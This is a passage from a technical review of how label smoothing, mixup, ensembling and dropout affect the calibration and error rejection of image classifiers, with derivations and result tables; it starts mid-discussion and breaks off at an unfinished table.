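To isolate the effect, Xia and colleagues trained networks that differed only in ε. On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S-16), leaving out mixup and CutMix because these also change the labels. They also trained DeepLabV3+, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, on Cityscapes street scenes.

Smoothing could slightly lower the error rate when the network answered everything. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse than the plain ones, and larger values of ε did more damage. The difference was greatest at the strictest risk limits. At a limit of 1%, every smoothed ImageNet network had close to zero coverage and would have had to pass nearly every image to a human.

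In one Cityscapes scene, the plain and smoothed networks both labelled part of the pavement as road. The plain network was fairly uncertain about those pixels compared with the rest of its predictions, but the smoothed network's predictions for them were among its most confident. A car that requests help from its driver only when confidence is low would do so with the plain network but probably not with the smoothed one.

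Xia and colleagues also tried two other confidence scores, the entropy of the softmax probabilities and a score based on the squares of those probabilities, and smoothing harmed both in much the same way as it harmed the MSP. Smoothing also made rejection worse for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for a text network that classified film reviews. On two small tabular datasets the effect was weaker, and the curves were noisy because the networks made few errors.

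### The extra push on the largest logit

Label smoothing keeps the targets for the most likely class in the same order across images. Suppose this class has a true probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.6 for another. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, smoothing changes these targets to about 0.81 and 0.54. A network that matched the smoothed targets perfectly on every image would therefore rank its predictions just as well as one that matched the original targets, so the harm to the ranking has to come from images that the network fits imperfectly.

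Xia and colleagues analyse it by comparing gradients. Let $\bar q_k$ be the true probability that an input belongs to class $k$, and let $p_k$ be the network's probability. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is

$$p_k - \bar q_k \quad \text{(plain)}, \qquad p_k - (1-\varepsilon)\bar q_k - \frac{\varepsilon}{K} \quad \text{(smoothed)}.$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $\varepsilon\bar q_k - \varepsilon/K$, the part that smoothing adds. For the class the network predicts, $\bar q_k$ is the probability that the prediction is right, or $1 - P_{\text{error}}$. The extra gradient on the largest logit is therefore

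$$\varepsilon(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

A positive gradient pushes the logit down. The term $\varepsilon/K$ is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The first term is larger when the prediction is more likely to be right.

For example, suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives two images the same confidence of 0.9, but its prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong on the first and a 60% chance on the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gradients on the largest logit are:

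| | $P_{\text{error}} = 0.05$ | $P_{\text{error}} = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.050 | +0.500 |
| Added by smoothing | +0.095 | +0.040 |
| Smoothed training | +0.045 | +0.540 |

With or without smoothing, training pushes down much harder on the doubtful prediction, as it should. But smoothing adds more than twice as much downward push to the prediction that is probably right as to the doubtful one. This shrinks the difference between the two gradients, which separates the images, from 0.55 to 0.495.

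In practice, training uses a single label per image instead of the true probabilities, which sharpens the contrast. If the prediction matches the label, smoothing adds 0.0999 to the gradient on the largest logit. If it doesn't, smoothing adds −0.0001 to that gradient and 0.0999 to the gradient on the correct class's logit. The 0.0999 pushes the correct class's logit down, which weakens the correction that would help the correct class overtake the wrong one.

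Results on test images are consistent with this account. Among predictions with similar confidence, Xia and colleagues found that the largest logit tended to be higher for errors than for correct answers in networks trained with label smoothing. In the ResNet-50 trained without it, the largest logit was about the same for both.

The argument describes only the pressure on one image's logits at one moment, whereas each training step changes weights that all images share. It gives the direction of the effect but not how many extra errors a network will accept. Large networks also end up classifying nearly all their training images correctly, so late in training almost every image gets the strong push. The contrast must then come largely from earlier in training and carry over to test images, which the derivation doesn't establish. The derivation also doesn't rule out Wang and colleagues' explanation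 that smoothing erases information about difficulty. The two explanations are compatible and may partly describe the same process.

If label smoothing makes likely errors harder to reject, a negative ε might make them easier to reject. Xia and colleagues could not test this because their training runs were too unstable. They point out that with a negative ε the loss has no minimum, since the network can keep lowering it by driving the logits of wrong classes toward minus infinity.

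### Photographs mixed with sketches

If poor fit is the cause, smoothing should do more harm on images unlike the training data. Xia and colleagues tested this with networks trained only on photographs, adding 50,889 sketches of the ImageNet classes to 40,000 ordinary test photographs. The table shows what the ResNet-50 accepted when it answered only the 10% of the combined set it was most confident about.

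| ε | Photographs accepted | Errors | Sketches accepted | Errors | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,940 | 94 | 1,148 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 | 1,666 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 | 2,280 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 | 2,362 | 647 | 10.0% |

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, accepted errors nearly doubled among photographs and quadrupled among sketches. The smoothed network accepted more sketches and was wrong on 18% of those it accepted, compared with 6% for the plain network. Smoothing nonetheless improved accuracy on the combined set. The vision transformer showed a weaker form of the same pattern, with 125 accepted errors under plain training, 260 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 548 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

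### Logit normalisation

Much of the lost performance can be recovered without retraining. Cattelan and Silva propose a post-hoc method that subtracts the mean logit $\mu$ from every logit and divides the result by its overall size:

$$z'_k = \frac{z_k - \mu}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_p = \Bigl(\sum_j |v_j|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

The largest $z'_k$ then replaces the MSP as the confidence score. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. An engineer tries a few whole numbers for $p$ and keeps whichever gives the best risk–coverage curve on held-out labelled images. Fewer than 500 images were enough to get close to the best result on ImageNet.

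For EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalisation raised the AUROC for separating right answers from errors from 77% to 87%. It also let the network keep its error rate to 2% while classifying 55% of images, whereas before it could not meet that limit at any coverage. Post-hoc tuning noticeably improved 58 of the 84 classifiers. For some of the others, such as the older VGG16, normalised logits were worse than the MSP. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend keeping the MSP whenever normalisation does not improve results on the held-out images. With that rule in place, a network's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it did at selective classification.

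Normalising the logits also improved rejection on corrupted images. A ResNet-50 with 80.8% accuracy on clean images fell to 58.9% at the second of five levels of corruption, such as noise and blur. To get back to 80.8% by rejecting images, it could keep 52% of them with the MSP and 59% with normalised logits. Cattelan and Silva chose $p$ using only clean images.

An example with two images from a 1,000-class task shows why normalisation helps smoothed networks. Suppose the first image has top logits of 10 and 9, the second has top logits of 12 and 11, and all the other logits are about 0. The MSP is 0.71 for the first image and 0.73 for the second. With $p = 5$, the normalised scores are 0.911 and 0.905, so the second image now ranks below the first. Normalisation penalises a high top logit when another logit is close to it. In a smoothed network, errors tend to have higher top logits than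 correct predictions of the same confidence, so the penalty moves errors down the ranking. In a plain network, the top logit adds little information about errors once the confidence is known, so normalisation barely helps.

Xia and colleagues support this with a proof that adding the same positive amount to every logit lowers the normalised score, provided that all the logits are positive and not all equal. The proof doesn't quite cover the method as people use it, which subtracts the mean logit and so cancels any such shift. In practice, the effect depends on the top few logits rising together while the rest stay near zero. When Xia and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence, in almost every group the normalised score fell as the top logit rose.

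Cattelan and Silva had explained the gain differently. In their account, an underconfident network spreads too much probability over hundreds of unlikely classes, and normalisation reduces the influence of their small logits. Xia and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why right and wrong answers should be affected differently, which any explanation of better ranking must do.

The small-logit explanation helps explain some results on temperature scaling. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling rarely changes the ranking, but in Galil and colleagues' tests it improved the AUROC of most networks, mainly those whose fitted temperature was below 1. A low temperature makes the confidence depend almost entirely on the gap between the top two logits. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, a temperature fitted in the usual way raised the AUROC from 77% to 81%, and one chosen for the best risk–coverage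 curve raised it to 86%. Temperature scaling can therefore help rejection in underconfident networks with many classes, though less than normalisation does.

Some errors remain highly confident even after normalisation. In another Cityscapes scene, a large misclassified area was still among the smoothed network's most confident predictions, and the plain network made much the same confident error. The normalised score is also not a probability, so a system that needs calibrated confidence as well as good rejection has to compute the confidence and the rejection score separately.

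### Mixup and other calibration methods

Other calibration methods also have this side effect. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, with several methods known to improve ECE. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from errors on CIFAR-10, and the area under the risk–coverage curve (the average risk over all levels of coverage, where lower is better) on CIFAR-100.

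| Network | AUROC, plain | Mixup | Smoothed | Average risk, plain | Mixup | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.8% | 86.9% | 81.9% | 9.39% | 9.50% | 11.12% |
| Wide ResNet | 93.2% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 5.20% | 5.05% | 5.83% |
| DenseNet | 92.9% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 6.74% | 6.48% | 7.62% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 7.70% | 7.09% | 8.35% |

Smoothing was worse than plain training in every row on both datasets. Mixup lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by two to four points, although it improved the ResNet-110's ECE from 4.1% to 3.0%. Its results on CIFAR-100 were mixed. It lowered average risk for three of the four networks, but part of that gain came from accuracy. After subtracting the lowest average risk possible at each network's accuracy, mixup was slightly worse than plain training for the Wide ResNet and the DenseNet, and better only for the ConvMixer. Someone who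 cares only about the error rate on accepted images might still prefer mixup on CIFAR-100.

Mixup's effect also depends on the threshold. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 also accepted 45% of its errors with plain training and 41% with mixup. The other three networks also accepted fewer errors with mixup, although the DenseNet's improvement was much smaller than the variation between runs. Since the AUROC still fell, mixup must have done worse at stricter thresholds, which accept only the more confident predictions. Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern for label smoothing.

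Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to underconfidence in correct answers. Mixup and smoothing improved ECE overall but made it worse on the correctly classified images, so the confidences of right and wrong answers overlapped more. Better calibration doesn't always cause this harm. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, cut the ResNet-110's ECE from 4.1% to 1.6% and left its AUROC almost unchanged at 90.7%. Temperature scaling hardly changed the ranking in these experiments, even when Zhu and colleagues chose the temperature on the test set.

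The case against mixup is weaker than the case against label smoothing because the harm is smaller and less consistent. Xia and colleagues did not test mixup and suggest it for future work. ImageNet training recipes often combine the two methods, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to the failures reported in the large surveys.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues suggest training methods that look for flat minima, meaning settings of the weights at which small changes rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. They reason that right answers that survive these changes should have a larger margin of confidence, and combining two of the methods improved both rejection and calibration. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) adds a theoretical analysis of why flat minima should help. It also reports that a network's ability to separate its errors from its right answers can overfit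 during training, so the final weights may not be the best for rejection. However, when Xia and colleagues trained their vision transformer with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for flat minima, label smoothing still made its rejection worse.

### Mixing in images from outside the task

*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) keeps mixup's blending but changes which images it blends and how it labels the result. It starts from Outlier Exposure, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs that adds images from outside the task to the training set and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for those images. Outlier Exposure made the network worse at detecting its own errors. On CIFAR-100, AUROC fell from 88.5% to 86.4% for a Wide ResNet and from 86.2% to 84.3% for a DenseNet.

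They attribute the loss to overly tight clusters, much like those Müller and colleagues saw under label smoothing. Outlier Exposure reduced the distances between images of the same class relative to the distances between classes. Tight clusters help separate known classes from unfamiliar images, which lie further away. But a misclassified image already lies close to the wrong class's cluster, and tightening the clusters makes it harder to distinguish from the images that belong there.

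OpenMix therefore adds an extra "reject" class to the network. It blends each training image $x$ with an outside image $\tilde{x}$ and divides the label in the same proportion:

$$\check{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\tilde{x}, \qquad \check{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{reject}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, a cat blended with an unrelated picture gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 reject". Ordinary mixup might label a similar blend "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog", which teaches the network to split its confidence between two real classes. The network also trains on the unblended images with their one-hot labels.

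Both changes are needed. Adding a reject class without blending the outside images gave little improvement, probably because those images are too different from the ones a network misclassifies. Blending makes them more similar. Zhu and colleagues report that the two changes together improve detection of errors and unfamiliar inputs without reducing accuracy. The main practical difficulty is finding suitable outside images. For the CIFAR experiments, they used a collection of 300,000 images from which all those of the CIFAR classes had been removed.

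## Mixup and calibration, alone and with ensembles

Like label smoothing, mixup trains a network on softened labels, but it also blends the inputs to match. This makes its effect on unblended images harder to predict. A small α often improves calibration, but a large α can leave the network badly underconfident.

### Why training on blends lowers confidence

When two blended images belong to different classes, the larger share of their label averages

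$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\alpha\,4^{\alpha}\,B(\alpha,\alpha)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This comes to 0.94 at α = 0.1, 0.84 at α = 0.4, 0.75 at α = 1 and 0.69 at α = 2.

In mixup training, an image labeled "0.75 cat" really is a quarter something else. A network that learned this rule perfectly would match its confidence to λ, so it would give an unblended test photograph (λ = 1) a confidence of 1, even when the average share in training is 0.75. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024), which studies the geometry of mixup-trained networks, describes λ as a gauge of the network's confidence in this sense.

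Real networks don't learn the rule perfectly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, use an earlier result that splits each blend into a fixed part and random noise that averages to zero. If $\bar\lambda$ is the average larger share, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average training image and label, the fixed part is

$$x' = \bar x + \bar\lambda\,(x - \bar x), \qquad y' = \bar y + \bar\lambda\,(y - \bar y).$$

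When all classes are equally common, the second equation is label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 1 - \bar\lambda$. At α = 1, ε is 0.25, far above the usual 0.1, and the target for the true class in a 10-class task is 0.775. But the first equation also moves each training image a quarter of the way towards the average image. Test images are not moved, so they lie further from the average, and a network whose probabilities kept rising linearly with that distance would give them a confidence of 1, undoing the smoothing. How much the probabilities actually rise depends on the network and its training, so α does not fix the final confidence as ε roughly does in label smoothing.

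A larger α also leaves fewer nearly clean images. At α = 1, only one blend in ten has a λ within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, point to another problem, manifold intrusion, in which a blend looks like a real image of some class but carries a different, softer label. The network then learns to give low confidence to an image that isn't ambiguous. They expect manifold intrusion to happen more often as α grows.

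*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites experiments by Rahaman and Thiery in which the mismatch between augmented training images and real test images harmed calibration. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) attributes the problem to how unrealistic the blended images look, and proposes generated images that mix the meaning of two classes while keeping the object whole.

### The 2019 experiments

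Thulasidasan and colleagues were the first to study the calibration of mixup networks in detail. They used four small image datasets, ImageNet and three text datasets. For text they blended the vectors that represent the words, since blending the words themselves would produce nonsense. Their results for an 18-layer ResNet show how much depends on α:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
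|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 10.0% | 79.5% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.5% | 8.9% | 79.1% | 6.6% |

Raising α to 1 barely reduced accuracy, but it made the ECE on CIFAR-10 five times as high. The overconfidence error, which counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, kept falling as α grew, so the rise in ECE came from underconfidence. In these experiments, calibration was usually best with α between 0.2 and 0.4.

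On ImageNet, mixup improved calibration more than label smoothing did for a 101-layer ResNeXt but not for a ResNet-50. It also improved calibration on all three text datasets.

Mixup gives the network new images as well as soft labels, and either could explain the better calibration. To separate the two effects, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images as usual but gave each blend the one-hot label of the class with the larger share. The calibration benefit disappeared. They concluded that one-hot labels are partly responsible for overconfidence. The extra images may still help, because they keep the network from memorising its training set. When training ran for 1,000 passes over the data instead of 200, the plain network's training loss fell to zero, while the mixup networks' loss stayed well above zero and their ECE did not trend upward.

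### When theory predicts an improvement

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, prove that mixup can lower ECE in a simple model. There are two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with $p$ dimensions:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*, \sigma^2 I).$$

The classifier estimates $\theta^*$ from $n$ training examples by a simple average and turns it into a probability:

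$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i, \qquad P(y = +1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2}}.$$

The formula for the probability would be right if $\hat\theta$ equalled $\theta^*$. With few examples per dimension, $\hat\theta$ also contains noise, which makes it longer without making it more informative. For large $n$ and $p$, the logits come out too large by a factor of about

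$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n\,\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}.$$

If $\lVert\theta^*\rVert = \sigma$, the logits are 1.5 times too large when there are half as many dimensions as examples, but only 1.05 times too large when there is one dimension for every 20 examples.

Mixup applies the same average to blended examples. Multiplying out the blends and averaging over all pairs makes the cross terms nearly cancel, which leaves

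$$\hat\theta^{\text{mix}} \approx \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\bigr]\,\hat\theta = \frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha+1}\,\hat\theta.$$

At α = 1 the factor is 2/3, so mixup divides every logit by 1.5. That is exactly right in the first case but far too much in the second, where it makes the classifier underconfident.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when $p/n$ lies within a certain range and $\theta^*$ is not too long, mixup lowers the ECE with high probability for some setting of the Beta distribution. When $p/n$ is close enough to zero, every fixed setting raises the ECE. If $\theta^*$ is long enough, the benefit of adding a little mixup grows with $p/n$. They extend the result to mild shifts in the data, and to nonlinear data if the classifier can first learn a map that nearly undoes the nonlinearity.

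Their experiments with fully connected networks fit the theory. At α = 1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup lowered ECE for wide and deep networks and sometimes raised it for small ones. Still, a deep network is not a linear average, and the theorem guarantees only that some good setting exists, so a default one may not work.

In this model, mixup has almost the same effect as temperature scaling with T = 1.5. The proof compares mixup with an unrecalibrated classifier, so it gives no reason to prefer mixup to temperature scaling when held-out data is available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mixup may be most useful when data is scarce and engineers are less likely to recalibrate.

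### The comparison after temperature scaling

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of recalibration. Wang had led the 2021 study that found this weakness in label smoothing. The experiments used four ResNets, four datasets and three values of α, with three runs of each. The table gives the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Plain | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 0.5 | Mixup, α = 1 |
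|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.4% → 0.8% | 2.5% → 1.1% | 8.0% → 1.3% | 13.8% → 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.8% → 0.8% | 2.6% → 1.1% | 6.6% → 1.0% | 10.5% → 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9% → 2.6% | 6.0% → 1.4% | 3.9% → 3.2% | 7.5% → 3.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.7% → 1.4% | 9.8% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 1.5% | 5.0% → 2.3% |

Across all four networks, mixup had lower ECE than plain training in 29 of 48 comparisons before scaling, but in only 7 after scaling, with two ties. Five of those 7 were at α = 0.1. The value of α also explains some earlier disagreements about mixup. Before scaling, mixup had lower ECE in 14 of 16 comparisons at α = 0.1, but in only 7 of 16 at α = 1.

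Most differences after scaling are small, often below half a percentage point. Temperature scaling removed most of the underconfidence at α = 1, so the loss in calibration is much smaller for an engineer who recalibrates. The appendix to the 2023 paper also reports cross-entropy after scaling, which takes accuracy into account. On that measure, mixup was better than plain training on CIFAR-100, about level on CIFAR-10, and worse on average on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. With histogram binning instead of temperature scaling, mixup's ECE was still higher than that of plain training in 15 of 18 comparisons.

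To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained networks that blended only the labels or only the images. These are their results for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, along with those of a remedy they propose:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.4% | 2.6% |
| Mixup, α = 0.1 | 78.5% | 1.4% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 80.5% | 3.1% |
| Blended labels, original images | 77.7% | 4.2% |
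| Blended images, one-hot labels | 76.8% | 2.0% |
| Mixup inference in training | 80.6% | 1.9% |

Blending only the images gave better calibration after temperature scaling than full mixup at α = 1, but without the gain in accuracy. Thulasidasan and colleagues found in 2019 that this kind of training did not improve calibration, but they measured ECE before scaling, so the two results are compatible. Soft labels reduce overconfidence, but they also seem to remove some of the variation in confidence that temperature scaling needs, as in the label-smoothing experiments.

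The remedy, mixup inference in training, keeps the blended images but recovers a separate prediction for each original image before computing the loss. It blends images $a$ and $b$ twice, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and passes both blends through the network to get logits $f_1$ and $f_2$. If the logits change linearly between the two images, then

$$z_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)f_1 - (1-\lambda_1)f_2}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}, \qquad z_b = \frac{\lambda_1 f_2 - \lambda_2 f_1}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}.$$

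For example, suppose one blend is 80% image $a$ and the other is 20% image $a$, and their "cat" logits are 5 and 2. The recovered logits are 6 for image $a$ and 1 for image $b$, and blending these in the original proportions gives 5 and 2 again. The network then trains on each recovered prediction with its one-hot label. Recovering the logits involves dividing by the difference between the two weights, so close weights magnify any error. Wang and colleagues therefore draw one weight from the upper half of the range and the other from the lower half, or require them to differ by more than 0.5.

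On CIFAR-100, this version kept the accuracy of strong mixup and had a lower ECE after scaling than plain training. Mixup with α = 0.1 had an even lower ECE but was two points less accurate. A similar separation step at test time also improved mixup networks, but it was no better than an ordinary ensemble with the same amount of computation.

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) compares plain and mixup-trained networks, with and without temperature scaling, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with some labels deliberately wrong. Temperature scaling usually improved the plain networks, but they still did worse than the mixup networks, which it hardly changed. A network that memorises wrong labels can become confidently wrong in particular regions of the input space, and a single temperature cannot correct those regions without affecting all the others.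 The clean benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used may therefore favour plain training more than real data with noisy labels would.

Several variants try to keep mixup's accuracy without harming calibration. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) adapts the mixing to the data and warns that temperature scaling can change which method looks best. RegMixup adds the loss on blended examples to the ordinary training loss instead of replacing it.

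### Averaging networks that are already underconfident

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which usually improves both accuracy and calibration. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that combining ensembles with mixup raised accuracy but made ECE worse.

An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities is never more confident than its members are on average. Its probability for a class is the mean of the members' probabilities for that class, and none of those can exceed that member's own confidence. The ensemble's confidence therefore equals the members' average confidence when they all choose the same class and is lower when they disagree. Ensembling also tends to raise accuracy. Together, these changes narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy if the members are overconfident,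 but widen it if they are underconfident.

Suppose three networks classify 100 images into two classes. They all agree on 82 images and are right on 80 of those. On the other 18 they split two to one, and the majority is right on 12. The ensemble is then right on 92 images, and each network is right on 90 if the errors are spread evenly. Suppose also that plain networks always have a confidence of 0.97, and that mixup networks make the same predictions with a confidence of 0.85.

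| | Plain | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Each network's ECE | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Ensemble's confidence, all agree (98% right) | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Ensemble's confidence, two against one (67% right) | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble's ECE | 0.6% | 11.2% |

When the mixup networks split two to one, the ensemble's confidence is (0.85 + 0.85 + 0.15)/3, or about 0.62, which is fairly close to its accuracy on those images. Nearly all of the calibration error comes from images on which the networks agree. Agreement makes an answer more likely to be right, but the average of three confidences of 0.85 is still 0.85, so the ensemble is underconfident. The mixup networks are individually better calibrated than the plain ones, but their ensemble is much worse calibrated than the plain ensemble.

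Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in Wide ResNets, both with deep ensembles of four separately trained networks and with BatchEnsemble, which needs less computation and memory because its four members share most of their weights. The table lists their remedy as "adjusted mixup".

| Ensemble | Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
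| BatchEnsemble | Plain | 96.2% | 1.8% | 81.9% | 2.8% |
| BatchEnsemble | Mixup | 97.0% | 6.4% | 83.1% | 9.7% |
| BatchEnsemble | Adjusted mixup | 96.9% | 1.2% | 83.0% | 2.3% |
| Deep ensemble | Plain | 96.7% | 0.8% | 82.7% | 2.1% |
| Deep ensemble | Mixup | 97.1% | 6.2% | 83.9% | 9.4% |
| Deep ensemble | Adjusted mixup | 97.0% | 1.9% | 83.7% | 5.2% |

The problem also appeared when they averaged predictions over 20 random dropout masks, and when they replaced mixup with label smoothing, particularly at ε = 0.2 or above. It did not appear with AugMix, which distorts and recombines versions of a single image without changing its label. This suggests that the soft labels are the cause.

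The adjusted version, CAMixup, applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. After each pass over the training data, it compares accuracy with average confidence for each class on held-out images to determine which classes get mixup in the next pass. On CIFAR-10, it applied mixup to cars and ships in fewer than 10% of passes, and to cats and dogs, which are harder to classify, in more than 80%.

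CAMixup kept nearly all of the accuracy gain. With BatchEnsemble, it also gave a lower ECE than plain training. On ImageNet, for example, ECE was 2.0% for plain training, 2.1% for mixup and 1.5% for CAMixup. For deep ensembles, CAMixup only partly reduced the harm to calibration, and Wen and colleagues leave a full solution to later work. One limitation is that CAMixup treats all images in a class the same, however easy or hard they are.

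Temperature scaling is a simpler option. Rahaman and Thiery, who independently found the same underconfidence, proposed applying temperature scaling to mixup ensembles. Wen and colleagues found that it also improved the ECE of CAMixup ensembles on ordinary test images, but not on corrupted ones.

### Corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain the CIFAR test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. Chun and colleagues used these corruptions to compare several training recipes for PyramidNet-200, a large image network, on CIFAR-100, but they measured ECE only on clean images.

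| Training | Clean error | Corrupted error | Clean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16.45% | 45.11% | 8.00% |
| Label smoothing | 16.73% | 46.50% | 2.51% |
| Mixup | 15.63% | 42.81% | 7.89% |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 15.91% | 42.20% | 15.20% |
| CutMix | 14.23% | 49.83% | 4.92% |
| CutMix and label smoothing | 15.55% | 51.01% | 7.91% |

Label smoothing cut the ECE by more than two-thirds but slightly raised the error on corrupted images. Mixup lowered the error on corrupted images but barely changed the ECE. CutMix had the lowest error on clean images in the table but did worse than plain training on corrupted images.

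The plain and mixup networks have almost the same ECE, but label smoothing, which lowers confidence, greatly reduced the plain network's ECE and nearly doubled the mixup network's. The plain network was therefore probably overconfident and the mixup network already underconfident. Chun and colleagues also attribute the poor result of combining mixup with label smoothing to confidence that is too low.

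The slight harm from label smoothing on corrupted images did not appear on ImageNet. Smoothing lowered a ResNet-50's corruption error from 77.6% to 74.4%, mixup lowered it to 71.9%, and the two together lowered it to 69.1%. These percentages are relative to the error of AlexNet, an older network. Mixup thus reduced errors on corrupted images in both settings, while the effect of label smoothing depended on the dataset or the network.

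Mixup's low confidence can improve calibration on corrupted images. As corruption gets worse, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, so even a network that is underconfident on clean images can become overconfident. In the BatchEnsemble experiments on CIFAR-100, mixup raised ECE from 2.8% to 9.7% on clean images but lowered it from 19.1% to 8.8% on corrupted ones. Mixup also raised accuracy on the corrupted images from 54.1% to 59.3%. Correcting the underconfidence with a temperature below 1, fitted on clean images, also raises confidence on corrupted images and may undo some of this benefit.

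Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, try to get good calibration on both kinds of image. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a network for the worst case among all data distributions within a small distance of the training data. Finding that worst case exactly is hard, so they approximate it by adding a penalty to the average loss on the blended examples:

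$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i + \rho\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\nabla_x L_i\rVert^q\right)^{1/q}$$

The penalty is large when small changes to the inputs would change the loss a lot, and ρ sets its strength. These are their results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.7% | 3.3% | 75.5% | 17.6% |
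| Mixup, α = 1 | 95.6% | 14.0% | 79.3% | 12.4% |
| Mixup, α = 1, with DRO | 96.0% | 7.5% | 80.8% | 7.3% |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | 95.7% | 2.5% | 77.0% | 10.1% |
| Mixup, α = 0.2, with DRO | 95.8% | 1.1% | 78.0% | 11.0% |

At α = 1, the penalty nearly halved ECE on clean images and cut it by about two-fifths on corrupted ones, but clean ECE was still more than twice the plain network's. Lowering α to 0.2, without the penalty, brought clean ECE below the plain network's but reduced accuracy on corrupted images by about two points. At α = 0.2, adding DRO slightly worsened calibration on corrupted images, and on CIFAR-100-C it raised ECE from 8.5% to 10.7%.

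Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the experiments do not compare DRO with temperature scaling, which needs less compute. The results also show that α alone is a poor guide to calibration. At α = 0.4, Hu and colleagues measured a clean ECE of 11.4% on CIFAR-10, whereas Thulasidasan and colleagues had measured 1.9% with a similar network. The two studies used different learning-rate schedules, and Thulasidasan and colleagues generally reported calibration at the point in training with the best validation result. Either difference could matter, so an α that worked well in one training recipe needs to be rechecked in another.

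## Dropout as a regulariser and as an uncertainty estimate

Label smoothing and mixup act only during training, but dropout can stay on at test time. Ordinary dropout turns its random masks off after training, whereas Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps them on, passes the same input through the network many times under different masks, and averages the outputs to get a prediction. Both versions can use the same trained weights, so an engineer can switch between them without retraining.

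### Averaging over random masks

With $S$ passes and masks $m_1, \dots, m_S$, the averaged probability of class $k$ for an input $x$ is

$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_k(x; m_s).$$

A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of this average, known as the predictive entropy:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k.$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and $\ln K$ when all $K$ classes have equal shares. Suppose four passes give these probabilities of "cat" for two photographs, with "dog" as the only alternative:

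| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the passes |
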